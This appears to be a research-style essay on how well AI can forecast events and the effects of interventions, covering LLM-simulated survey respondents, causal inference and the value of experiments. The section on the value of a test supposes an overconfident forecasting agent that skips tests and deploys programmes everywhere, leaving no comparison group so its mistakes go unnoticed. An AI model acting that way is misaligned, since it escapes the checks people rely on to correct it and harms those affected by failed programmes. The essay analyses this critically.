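In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander gives odds of about 70–30 that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who argues that forecasting may be near its limit. Reeves cites a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and film takings. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Thousands of people betting money barely improved on a model that uses each team's record of wins and losses, so perhaps there was little left to predict.

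Alexander replies that these percentages look small partly because almost any improvement would. Accounting for how good the two teams were, and not just which was at home, reduced the error only about twice as much as then switching from the simple model to the market. Football leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The 2010 study had tested this objection by looking only at games between a winning and a losing team. The difference was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the simple model.

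His stronger point is that politics differs from sport. In the football data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from saying 50% every time. On Metaculus questions, the professionals' score was 0.13 better. So world events can't be as unpredictable as football games. But this doesn't show that anyone could beat the professionals, because saying 50% every time is a very weak baseline when some questions are easy. Suppose that half the questions on a list are about events with a 1% chance and the rest are coin tosses. A forecaster who knows only which questions are which will have an expected Brier score of 0.13, which is 0.12 better than the baseline and the best anyone could do on this list.

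Alexander then estimates how high AI might score. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person gets about 0, the best AI forecasting agents about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Each of his three "anchors" takes an earlier advance and assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as that advance improved on what came before it.

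| The AI's lead over people would match | Highest AI score | Average probability for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess computers over the best players | 85 | 62% |

The last column makes the gains look smaller than they are, because even a rise from 50% to 54% would take forecasts that an insurer or a government would pay well for. Suppose an AI could divide the events that a market puts at 50% into two equal groups, with true chances of 64% and 36%. It would give the events that happened an average probability of 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. To reach 62%, it would need to divide them into groups with true chances of about 75% and 25%.

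The anchors are much weaker evidence that such gains are possible. Each extrapolates from an assumed advance, so none measures how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Chess is an especially doubtful guide because it has no hidden information or luck. A better player can always, in principle, find a better move, whereas a forecaster may already have used everything there is to know. The chess anchor also triples the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Alexander puts Samotsvety at between 40 and 50, based partly on the team's own publicity, so the tripled gap could be anywhere from 15 to 45 points. He acknowledges this uncertainty, describing some of his reference points as "napkin-math".

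He also suggests that some long-range questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, might have almost no irreducible error, because a genius who understood AI and economics well enough could work out the answer. This is hard to accept because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has drafted and on how voters react to the first job losses. A forecaster who was right about the technology could still be wrong about both.

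### What a million forecasts can show

*The knowability of the future*, the largest study of collective forecasts, examines about a million resolved prediction-market contracts from four platforms, in twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years. Overall, the prices were well calibrated, even early on, when traders had little information. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on what appears to be the same study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. It adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

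Good overall calibration can hide such errors because they cancel out. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred possible wars and a hundred possible bank failures, and ten of the wars and thirty of the bank failures happen. The market is perfectly calibrated overall, but its forecasts are twice the actual rate for wars and two-thirds of the actual rate for bank failures. Anyone using such forecasts to prepare for wars needs to know how well calibrated they have been for wars, and large wars are so rare that the record may be too short to reveal the bias.

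The study also can't show how close the markets are to the limit of what can be predicted. A market can be perfectly calibrated while giving 70% to a mix of events, some more likely than that and some less. A forecaster who could tell them apart would score better, but the market's own record doesn't show whether anyone could. The only direct way to prove that the best current forecaster can be improved on is to find one that scores better.

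If there is little room for improvement, the evidence will be less direct. Scores would level off even as developers kept improving their models, and agents built in different ways would get the same events wrong, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did with the same children. But agents that use the same sources can also make the same mistakes because of gaps in those sources, so a plateau would be more convincing if it also appeared among agents with private data and no access to market prices.

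## How well can the effect of an intervention be forecast before it is tried?

A gym chain that wants its members to exercise more needs to forecast a new programme's treatment effect, which is the difference in how much members would exercise with the programme and without it. Only one of these outcomes will ever happen, so the most direct way to check the forecast is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the programme.

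A model can predict outcomes well and still miss the effect of an intervention. Suppose half the members of a gym get a programme that raises their weekly visits by a tenth of a standard deviation. Whether a member got the programme explains only 0.25% of the variance in visits, so a model could ignore the programme and have almost the same R².

But a forecaster can also be better at effects than at outcomes, because errors that are the same in both worlds cancel. If the forecasts for the two worlds each have a typical error of σ, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, then

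typical error in the effect = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

If a forecaster's estimates of support for a carbon tax are typically off by 10 percentage points, both with and without a campaign message, the estimate of the message's effect will typically be off by about 2 points when the correlation between the two errors (ρ) is 0.98, and by about 14 points when ρ is 0. Even a 2-point error is large, because a single message often moves opinion by only a few points.

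### What experts predicted

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of a simple experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to press two keys alternately as often as they could. The researchers randomly varied the encouragement, which included payment for each hundred points, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. The experts saw the results of three versions and predicted the other 15. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. More senior or more widely cited experts were no more accurate. As a group, the experts beat non-experts at predicting how much the workers would do, but not at ranking the 15 versions.

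Forecasts were much less accurate for an experiment in a real gym chain. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports a megastudy, one large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get 61,293 gym members to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one offered a small reward for returning after a missed workout. Public health professors, behavioural science practitioners and members of the public were asked to predict the programmes' effects, and their predictions had a correlation close to zero with the results.

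The two tasks differed in ways that probably matter. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had three results to show them the scale, and their 15 versions included some strong incentives and some weak ones. The gym programmes were all serious attempts by specialists, so there may have been less difference between them to predict. Each group had only about a thousand members on average, which also made the measured effects noisy. Noise limits the correlation that even a perfect forecaster can reach:

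highest correlation = √(variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance due to noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the limit is about 0.71. Noise would bring the correlation for good forecasts down to nearly zero only if the programmes were almost equally effective.

### Simulated respondents

Language models can forecast an experiment by answering in the role of its participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, using 70 preregistered survey experiments that had measured 469 effects on 119,330 Americans. They mostly used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

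taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in a German newspaper, describes how the simulation worked. The researchers gave GPT-4 the design of the experiment, the answer scale and a profile of an invented participant, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The model then estimated how that person would respond. The researchers did this for a representative set of profiles and compared the simulated answers across the experiment's conditions. If people who read a message gave an average answer of 62 on a 100-point scale and people who read nothing gave 58, the predicted effect was 4 points.

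The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's predictions with the human forecasts worked better than using either alone. People and the model must therefore have made partly different mistakes. The model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

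GPT-4 might have memorized published results, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed studies that were neither published nor posted online before the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high. Prominent open-weight models also did well. Newer models are harder to vet this way, as Hewitt told Stanford University (2025), because their training data may include more of the existing experiments.

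The correlations were lower when the researchers then tested 15 megastudies with 606 effects, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The drop therefore probably reflects a harder task more than a weakness peculiar to the model. Interventions aimed at the same outcome may have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank.

GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. taz reports that human forecasters overestimated them too.

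### Right order, wrong size

A strong correlation and a twofold error are compatible because correlation ignores scale. Doubling every prediction, or adding ten to each, leaves the correlation exactly as it was. To see whether predictions have the right size, researchers fit a line to past experiments:

actual effect = intercept + slope × predicted effect.

The slope is called the calibration slope. If it is 1 and the intercept is 0, predictions of every size are right on average.

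Suppose a city is choosing between two vaccination campaigns, and a model predicts that they will raise uptake by 10 and 4 percentage points. If the calibration slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0, the best estimates are 5 and 2 points, so the first campaign is still better. If that campaign costs $300,000 and reaches 100,000 people, the raw forecast implies 10,000 extra vaccinations at $30 each, while the corrected one implies 5,000 at $60 each. A city willing to pay up to $40 per extra vaccination would approve the campaign based on the raw forecast but reject it after the correction. Halving every effect can therefore change whether any campaign is worth running, though not which one gives the most for its money.

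Overestimating an effect can also leave an experiment with too few participants to detect it. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so researchers who plan for an effect of 10 points will have only a quarter of the participants they need to detect one of 5.

For some purposes, though, it is enough to rank interventions by their effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could help identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to have a Covid vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them, and someone who wants to do harm could use the ranking without knowing exactly how much harm the worst post would do.

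Slopes below 1 are what one should expect from an imperfect forecaster who doesn't hold back, because

calibration slope = correlation × (spread of actual effects ÷ spread of predicted effects).

If predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the real effects, the slope of real effects on predictions is 0.8 even when both vary by the same amount, and 0.5 when the predictions vary 1.6 times as much. A forecaster can therefore correct the size of each prediction by multiplying it by the slope found in earlier experiments and adding any intercept.

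*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) tests a more general version of this correction on artificial data, where the true effect is known. The raw simulated answers gave an effect of about 0.75, against a true effect of 0.30. The correction recovered the true value almost exactly, but the data were designed to satisfy its assumptions. In practice, the new experiment has to resemble the ones used to estimate the slope. A slope estimated from surveys about political messages may be wrong for a gym experiment. Rescaling also can't correct the order if the simulation ranks the interventions wrongly.

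### Field experiments and copies of individuals

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they pay a bill or turn up for work. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that accuracy was lower for studies about gender or in non-Western settings. The 78% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most published interventions work, someone who always predicts success will often be right. A model can also choose the correct outcome without knowing how large the effect is.

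Forecasters also need to know who will respond to an intervention. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, the simulations recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a reminder might help people who forget appointments and annoy people who don't. A clinic couldn't decide whom to remind using a model that correctly predicts the average effect but misses this difference.

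Some researchers try to capture such differences by making a digital copy of each participant. The best-known attempt, by Park and colleagues, used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the copies matched people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the copies would get 68% right.

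Thinner profiles have worked less well. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* also reports a test in which 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would react to 56 mock social media posts, and 27 language models tried to predict each person's reactions from a profile (described in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*). The models' predictions matched people's answers 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common response would have matched them 79.3% of the time. In a second test, which asked only whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect. Longer profiles hardly helped. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes another study in which digital copies of people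 did not yet reproduce those people's views.

A model can predict an average effect well even if it predicts individuals poorly, because errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel. Matching individuals' answers closely also doesn't guarantee a good prediction of an effect. For example, a model that only repeated what each person had said in an interview would match most of their later answers, but it would predict that no message changes anyone's mind.

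### Training on past experiments

Developers can also train a model directly on experimental data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, and used some of them to fine-tune (further train) a fairly small open model. On studies not used in training, the fine-tuned model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers than the original model's. Another version of the paper reports a 26% improvement.

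The gain was larger, 71%, when the model had trained on some conditions of an experiment and had to predict the others. This suggests that testing a few versions of an intervention can greatly improve forecasts for closely related ones. But the gain is in predicting the whole distribution of answers, most of which usually doesn't depend on the intervention. Suppose 68% of people agree with a statement before reading a message and 72% agree afterwards. A model that predicts 70% both times is within two percentage points of each figure but predicts no effect.

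### Experiments without people

If human behaviour were the only obstacle to forecasting, forecasts of experiments on computer programs should be excellent. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had language models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging its predictions with the first's. Five recent language models then predicted each new score from the task, the program, its current score and the exact change to the code. Unlike a voter or a gym member, a program can be run both with and without the change, so the researchers could observe each effect directly.

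The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its R² was 0.49, and the weakest model's was 0.13. This R² is the squared correlation, so it doesn't penalise predictions for being consistently too large or too small. Results varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds.

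The accuracy might be lower in normal use. In half the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, to get a mixture of results. A developer choosing among ideas that are all meant to help would probably see smaller differences in their effects.

Even an R² of 0.49 is useful for choosing what to try. Under a simple model with normally distributed gains, a forecaster's top-ranked idea beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. This fraction is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for the weakest model.

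Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, the opposite of what Ashokkumar and colleagues found for social experiments. Much of this contrast arises because Bansal and colleagues measured how predictions vary with actual results, which gave a slope of 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who has only a prediction needs the calibration slope, which measures how results vary with predictions. The two slopes multiply to R², which is 0.49 here, so the calibration slope is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.8. When the model predicted a large change, the real change was therefore about 20% smaller on average. The same calculation gives slopes between about 0.6 and 0.8 for all five models, so a user should shrink the models' predictions here too.

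A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would also seem to underestimate large changes, because its slope on Bansal and colleagues' measure would be 0.49. It can't foresee everything that makes some changes unusually large, so it rightly predicts something closer to the average.

### Is imitation enough?

Critics object that a language model imitates what people write, which differs from modelling what they do. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that a model told to answer as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer matches patterns in text about what someone like that might say, rather than drawing an answer from the population of such farmers. This can work well for widely discussed subjects but fail in new situations.

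Madden also cites evidence that simulated answers often vary too little, which makes them look more precise than they are and can inflate standardized effects. A 3-point shift in the average answer is 0.1 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30 points, but 0.2 if it is 15. Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem, because they all share whatever bias the model has. In some simulations, earlier answers stay in the model's context while it generates new ones, so its predictions can drift or depend on the order in which it simulates people.

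The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a longer-term decline in which simulated results become part of the data for later simulations. Bickley cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that AI can give researchers an illusion of understanding, because a good forecast may come with a plausible but wrong explanation.

The main reply is that a forecast can be useful without an explanation. Human experts don't have a tested model of behaviour either, and on the survey experiments GPT-4 did about as well as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. That was a single study, but Ashokkumar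 and colleagues' results for unpublished experiments are much harder to dismiss as the model recalling published findings.

Anthis and colleagues, in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), accept many of the criticisms but think the problems can be addressed. They list too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling the questioner what they seem to want to hear), "alienness" (reaching humanlike answers by non-human means) and poor generalisation to new settings. Fine-tuning models on real people's answers can reduce some of these problems. Researchers can also use simulated answers alongside human data, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* recommends.

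For a forecasting agent, generalisation seems the most serious of the five. The unpublished experiments were new to GPT-4 but of a familiar kind, in which Americans read something and answered questions about it. Success on them shows that the model can fill gaps between experiments it has read about. It is only weak evidence that the model can forecast the effects of a programme unlike any that researchers have tried, or one that has to change what people do for months. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect old patterns to fail in such cases. Madden accepts using models to fill gaps, as long as researchers state the scope of that use and check the results against human answers. A better test for unfamiliar interventions would be to have agents register forecasts of their effects on real behaviour before anyone runs them, and to score the predicted sizes of the effects as well as their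 order.

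## What can an experiment show that a forecast cannot?

Suppose half the pupils in a town attend after-school tutoring. Of those who attend, 80% pass their final exam, compared with 20% of the rest. A forecaster with these records can predict results fairly well by giving each pupil who attends an 80% chance of passing and each of the others a 20% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for giving every pupil a 50% chance. Now the town asks what would happen if it sent every pupil to tutoring.

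If tutoring causes pupils to pass, tutoring all of them would raise the pass rate from 50% to 80%. But perhaps tutoring does nothing, and the half of pupils who are motivated are more likely both to sign up for it and to pass. Tutoring everyone would then leave the pass rate at 50%. We would expect exactly the same records under either explanation, so even a million of them would not be evidence for one over the other.

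A randomised experiment can separate them. If a coin toss decides who attends, the two groups will be about equally motivated. If tutoring works, about 80% of the pupils sent to it will pass and 20% of the others. If only motivation matters, about 50% of each group will pass. Suppose the town tries this with 20 pupils, and 8 of the 10 sent to tutoring pass, compared with 2 of the other 10. That result is 47 times as probable if tutoring works as it is if only motivation matters. The experiment can be this small because the two explanations predict such different pass rates. Detecting a three-point rise in the pass rate would take thousands of pupils.

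The truth may also lie between the two explanations, but the records do set some limits. Of the half who attend, 80% pass with tutoring. Nobody knows how many of the other half would pass with it, so the figure could be anywhere from none to all. If the tutoring stays equally good with more pupils, sending everyone would give a pass rate between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, cancelling the tutoring would give between 10% and 60%. The effect of sending everyone instead of no one could therefore be anything from −20 to +80 percentage points, so the records don't help in deciding between the two.

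In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) gave mock advice to officials who can't risk an honest evaluation of a programme for pupils. His advice was to compare the pupils who completed it with those who dropped out or never came. Pupils who complete a programme tend to have more determination and steadier families, so they will do better even if it is worthless. Selection can also make a useful programme look like a failure. If a town offers help only to the people who need it most, they may still do worse than everyone else afterwards.

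### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how likely a pupil who attends tutoring is to pass. Doing covers how likely a pupil would be to pass if the town sent them to tutoring. Imagining covers whether a particular pupil who attended and passed would have failed without tutoring.

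Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the layer above. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which contains background variables, such as motivation, that need not be observed, and a rule that sets each observed variable from the background variables and other observed variables. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value, such as "attends", and leaves the others unchanged. Two models can predict exactly the same observations but different results from the same intervention, as the two explanations of the tutoring records do.

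By the causal hierarchy theorem, the three layers remain distinct in almost every model, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Seeing and doing are distinct without exception, because for every model, another produces the same observations but gives a different answer to at least one question about interventions. The proof assumes that there are finitely many observed variables, that each has finitely many possible values, and that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. It also assumes that the observed probabilities are known perfectly, so more records of the same kind can't help. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing power can't either.

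*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information about interventions is missing from a description of observations. For one family of models, a description of fixed length can answer every question about observations, however many variables there are, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. Ten times as many variables therefore require about a hundred times as much information. These are worst cases constructed for the proof, and the gap may be much smaller in practice.

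A forecasting agent could predict the effects of interventions without contradicting the theorem. To answer a question in one layer, an agent needs knowledge from that layer or a higher one, and a language model was trained on reports of many past experiments. That may be how GPT-4 predicted the results of so many survey experiments.

Experiments don't reach the third layer. Suppose half the pupils in each group pass. The tutoring may have affected nobody, or it may have caused every pupil who would have failed to pass and every pupil who would have passed to fail. The pass rates are the same either way, so the experiment can't show which happened.

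### What good records can replace

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers can often learn about causes from records if they add assumptions about how the records came about. In one of their invented examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors can't see who is resistant, but they give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only resistant patients have high blood pressure.

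If the records include blood pressure, a forecaster can get the right answer without an experiment. Among patients with high blood pressure, all survive with the drug and 70% survive without it. Among the others, about 2% survive with it and 31% without it. High blood pressure affects 24% of patients, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives the correct overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it.

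These records are also more useful than an experiment that reports only the average effect. Such an experiment would show that the drug lowers survival by 15 points, and hospitals might stop using it. But 44% of patients survive under the doctors' current practice, which is more than would survive if everyone or no one received the drug.

The method works only if nothing else that affects survival also influenced the doctors' choices. If the doctors also favoured patients who looked strong, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison would be biased, and the records might not show it. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure for checking whether a set of assumptions and the available data are enough to compute an answer to a question, but it can't guarantee that the assumptions are true. Campbell warned that adjusting for recorded differences between people usually removes only part of the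 bias.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes a rule or an accident creates comparable groups, much as a coin toss would. Campbell pointed out that the American military did not draft men taller than 6 feet 6 inches. Researchers could compare the later lives of men just below the limit who had served with those of men just above it who would otherwise have been drafted. A few inches of height should make little difference to later income, so a sudden change in income at the limit would probably be due to military service. This method is called regression discontinuity. A town that tutors every pupil who scores below 50 on a test could use it by comparing pupils who scored 49 with pupils who scored 50. The comparison would show little about how tutoring affects the best pupils, because their scores are far from the cut-off.

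A reform that starts everywhere at once is harder to learn from. In 1955 Connecticut had a record number of traffic deaths, and its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the following year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell replied that deaths had often changed by similar amounts before the crackdown. Ribicoff had also acted after an exceptionally bad year, and such years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Dry weather or wider use of seat belts might have helped too. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, partly because deaths did not rise in any of the next few years. But the drop in a single year could not show how many lives it had saved.

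A natural experiment can replace a planned one if somebody has already tried the intervention and something unrelated to the outcome decided who received it. Many important questions don't meet both conditions. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* recounts how American researchers and officials who studied welfare reform became convinced between 1975 and 1985 that randomised trials had no adequate alternative. They advocated such trials, so their view is not neutral, but they had to evaluate new programmes for which there was often no natural experiment to study.

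### What is a test worth?

Even if only an experiment can answer a question, the answer may not be worth its cost. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a test is run first. Suppose a programme has a 0.6 chance of working. It gains 10 if it works and loses 8 if it doesn't, and doing nothing gains 0. Starting it now has an expected gain of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

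A perfect test would let the town start the programme only if it works, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The test is therefore worth 6 − 2.8 = 3.2.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the programme works. If the town starts the programme only after a positive result, it will start a programme that works with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and one that doesn't with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The expected gain is

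0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 8 = 5.08.

This test is worth 5.08 − 2.8 = 2.28, so the town should run it if the cost, including any harm from the delay, is less than 2.28. If ten towns faced the same decision and the programme would work either in all of them or in none, one test could guide them all and would be worth 22.8.

A test has this value only because it can change the decision. Starting the programme is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 8/18, or about 44%. After a negative result, the chance falls from 60% to about 14%, so the town should drop the programme.

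Now suppose that a forecasting agent wrongly believes the chance is 0.98. By its own calculation, a negative result would lower the chance only to

(0.98 × 0.1) ÷ (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.84.

That is still well above 44%, so the agent would start the programme whatever the test showed. It therefore values the test at zero. The table shows the same calculation for three beliefs.

| Believed chance that the programme works | Expected gain from starting now | Expected gain from testing first | Value placed on the test |
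|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 5.08 | 2.28 |
| 0.80 | 6.40 | 7.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 | 9.64 | 9.64 | 0 |

Overconfidence thus removes an agent's reason to test. If the true chance is 0.6, an agent that believes it is 0.98 gives up an expected 2.28 by not testing, but its own calculations show no loss. Even an agent that believes the chance is 0.80 would not give up 1 for the test, though the test's true value is more than twice that. If it believed the chance was above about 0.88, it would see no value in the test. The agent that believes 0.98 would value even a perfect test at only 0.16.

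An agent with good reasons to be 98% confident that a programme will work would be right to skip the test, so skipping it doesn't show that the agent is overconfident. To find that out, one would have to check how often the programmes it rated at 98% worked. But this often requires a comparison group, and an agent that gives every programme to everyone will never have one, so its mistakes could go unnoticed for years. Somebody else may have to insist on the tests, or at least replace the agent's 98% with the past success rate of similar programmes.

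### Popper and Campbell on reform

The idea that reformers should expect to be wrong is much older than AI. Popper, whose argument against predicting history came up earlier, proposed "piecemeal social engineering." In a passage quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, he describes a reformer who knows how little he knows, takes small steps, checks the results against what he expected, and avoids changes so large that he could no longer tell what had caused what. According to an encyclopedia entry, *piecemeal social engineering*, Popper considered this the only kind of social engineering that reason could justify, because nobody can predict how knowledge will grow.

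Forecasts still have a place in Popper's method because they give a reformer something to check results against. But comparing a result with a forecast doesn't show what caused the result. Connecticut's governor, for example, correctly expected deaths to fall but had no comparison group. Campbell's proposals add one. If a programme has too few places, officials can allocate them by lottery. If a reform can't start everywhere at once, they can choose at random which districts get it first and compare them with the districts that get it last. For a pilot project, they can pair similar areas and draw lots to decide which area in each pair gets the project.

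Campbell thought the main obstacle to testing reforms was political. Politicians present reforms "as though they were certain to be successful", so an honest evaluation can only embarrass them. He called officials in this position "trapped". The overconfident agent sees nothing to gain from a test, while a trapped official may avoid one because of what it could reveal, and in both cases nobody learns whether the reform works.

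Campbell's remedy was for politicians to commit themselves to the problem instead of to one solution. They could promise to try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if there was no significant improvement. A policy's failure would then no longer be the politician's failure. Campbell later imagined a whole society run this way, in an essay summarised in AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*. He asks whether Popper's "open society", which welcomes criticism of its own institutions, could also test its reforms and drop those that fail.

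Econlib objects to Popper's optimism about piecemeal reform by pointing to American health care, which grew out of such reform and is widely thought to have serious flaws. The example does show that small steps can lead to a bad system. Each change may improve on the previous arrangement, while reaching a much better system would require many changes at once. But small reforms are not necessarily experiments. If nobody checked what each change had achieved, the health system is evidence against piecemeal reform without testing, which Popper didn't recommend.

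### Can intelligence replace data?

The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent reasoner would need far less data than people do. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, people much cleverer than us see stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. The people work out that universe's physics from the first few pictures and eventually outwit the beings who sent them.

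The story is fiction and so isn't evidence, but Yudkowsky also gives an argument. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. Human scientists fall far short of this limit. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

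In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist argues that it could not. Most of the bits in a video repeat one another, so the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. The video also can't show that two apples attract each other, as Newton's theory says they do, because a light breeze pushes on them with billions of times as much force. To measure such a weak attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with heavy balls and shield it from the wind. An AI that saw only falling apples would have no reason to prefer gravity between masses to simpler explanations, such as a camera inside an accelerating spaceship.

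Some readers of the physicist's essay replied that general relativity may seem simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics. Others argued that apples could not exist under Newton's laws alone, so seeing one is a clue to deeper physics. The physicist answered that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were generated by programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity. The dispute is partly about what Yudkowsky meant, since thinking of a theory takes much less evidence than establishing it. The physicist also accepts that a real AI would have much more evidence than a few frames, and could make discoveries far faster than people have.

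Yudkowsky grants that data provides no information about a quantity with which it is completely uncorrelated. The tutoring records are equally probable under both explanations, so even a perfect reasoner can't use them to choose between the two. It might favor the simpler explanation, but if it thought "tutoring causes passing" was simpler than an explanation involving hidden motivation, it would be wrong in every town where motivation was the cause.

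His argument is stronger if the reasoner can use evidence beyond the table. It might read the pupils' messages, learn why each of them signed up, find towns where a bus strike kept some pupils away, and combine this with everything people have written about teaching. An agent that did this well could make many experiments unnecessary and design better ones. The 20-pupil experiment shows how little data a good design sometimes needs. This is a serious reason to expect highly capable agents to need fewer experiments than people do.

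But physics is an unusually favourable case. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the laws of physics being fairly simple, so that one can learn a lot from a little evidence. The effect of a social programme depends on countless facts about particular people and places, many of which nobody has recorded, and knowing the laws of physics would not reveal them. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) similarly distinguishes questions that need a better idea from questions for which the necessary information is missing. It argues that even someone who knew every molecular rule might have to run a trial to learn what a drug does to a whole body. It adds that people often can't tell beforehand whether a shortcut exists, and find out only by looking for one and failing.

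## How are forecasts and experiments combined in practice?

A team that can forecast and run experiments can use its forecasts to decide what to test, then use the results to improve its forecasts. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers are helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. They have a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants, but only enough people to test three. The numbers below are invented to show how such a team might proceed.

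Before testing anything, the team writes down a forecast for each idea. One idea is to text people who began an application but didn't finish it. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating a realistic average effect by first considering how the effect varies. If 40% of these people are undecided, and the message persuades one in ten of them, it will raise the completion rate by 4 percentage points. The team is unsure of both figures, so it records a forecast of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2. The messages are worth their cost if they raise the rate by at least 2 points, which has an 84% chance under this forecast.

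The team then drops the ideas with poor forecasts. Among the rest, it looks for the tests most likely to change what the city does. These may not be tests of the most promising ideas, because when an idea is almost certain to work, the result is unlikely to change the decision.

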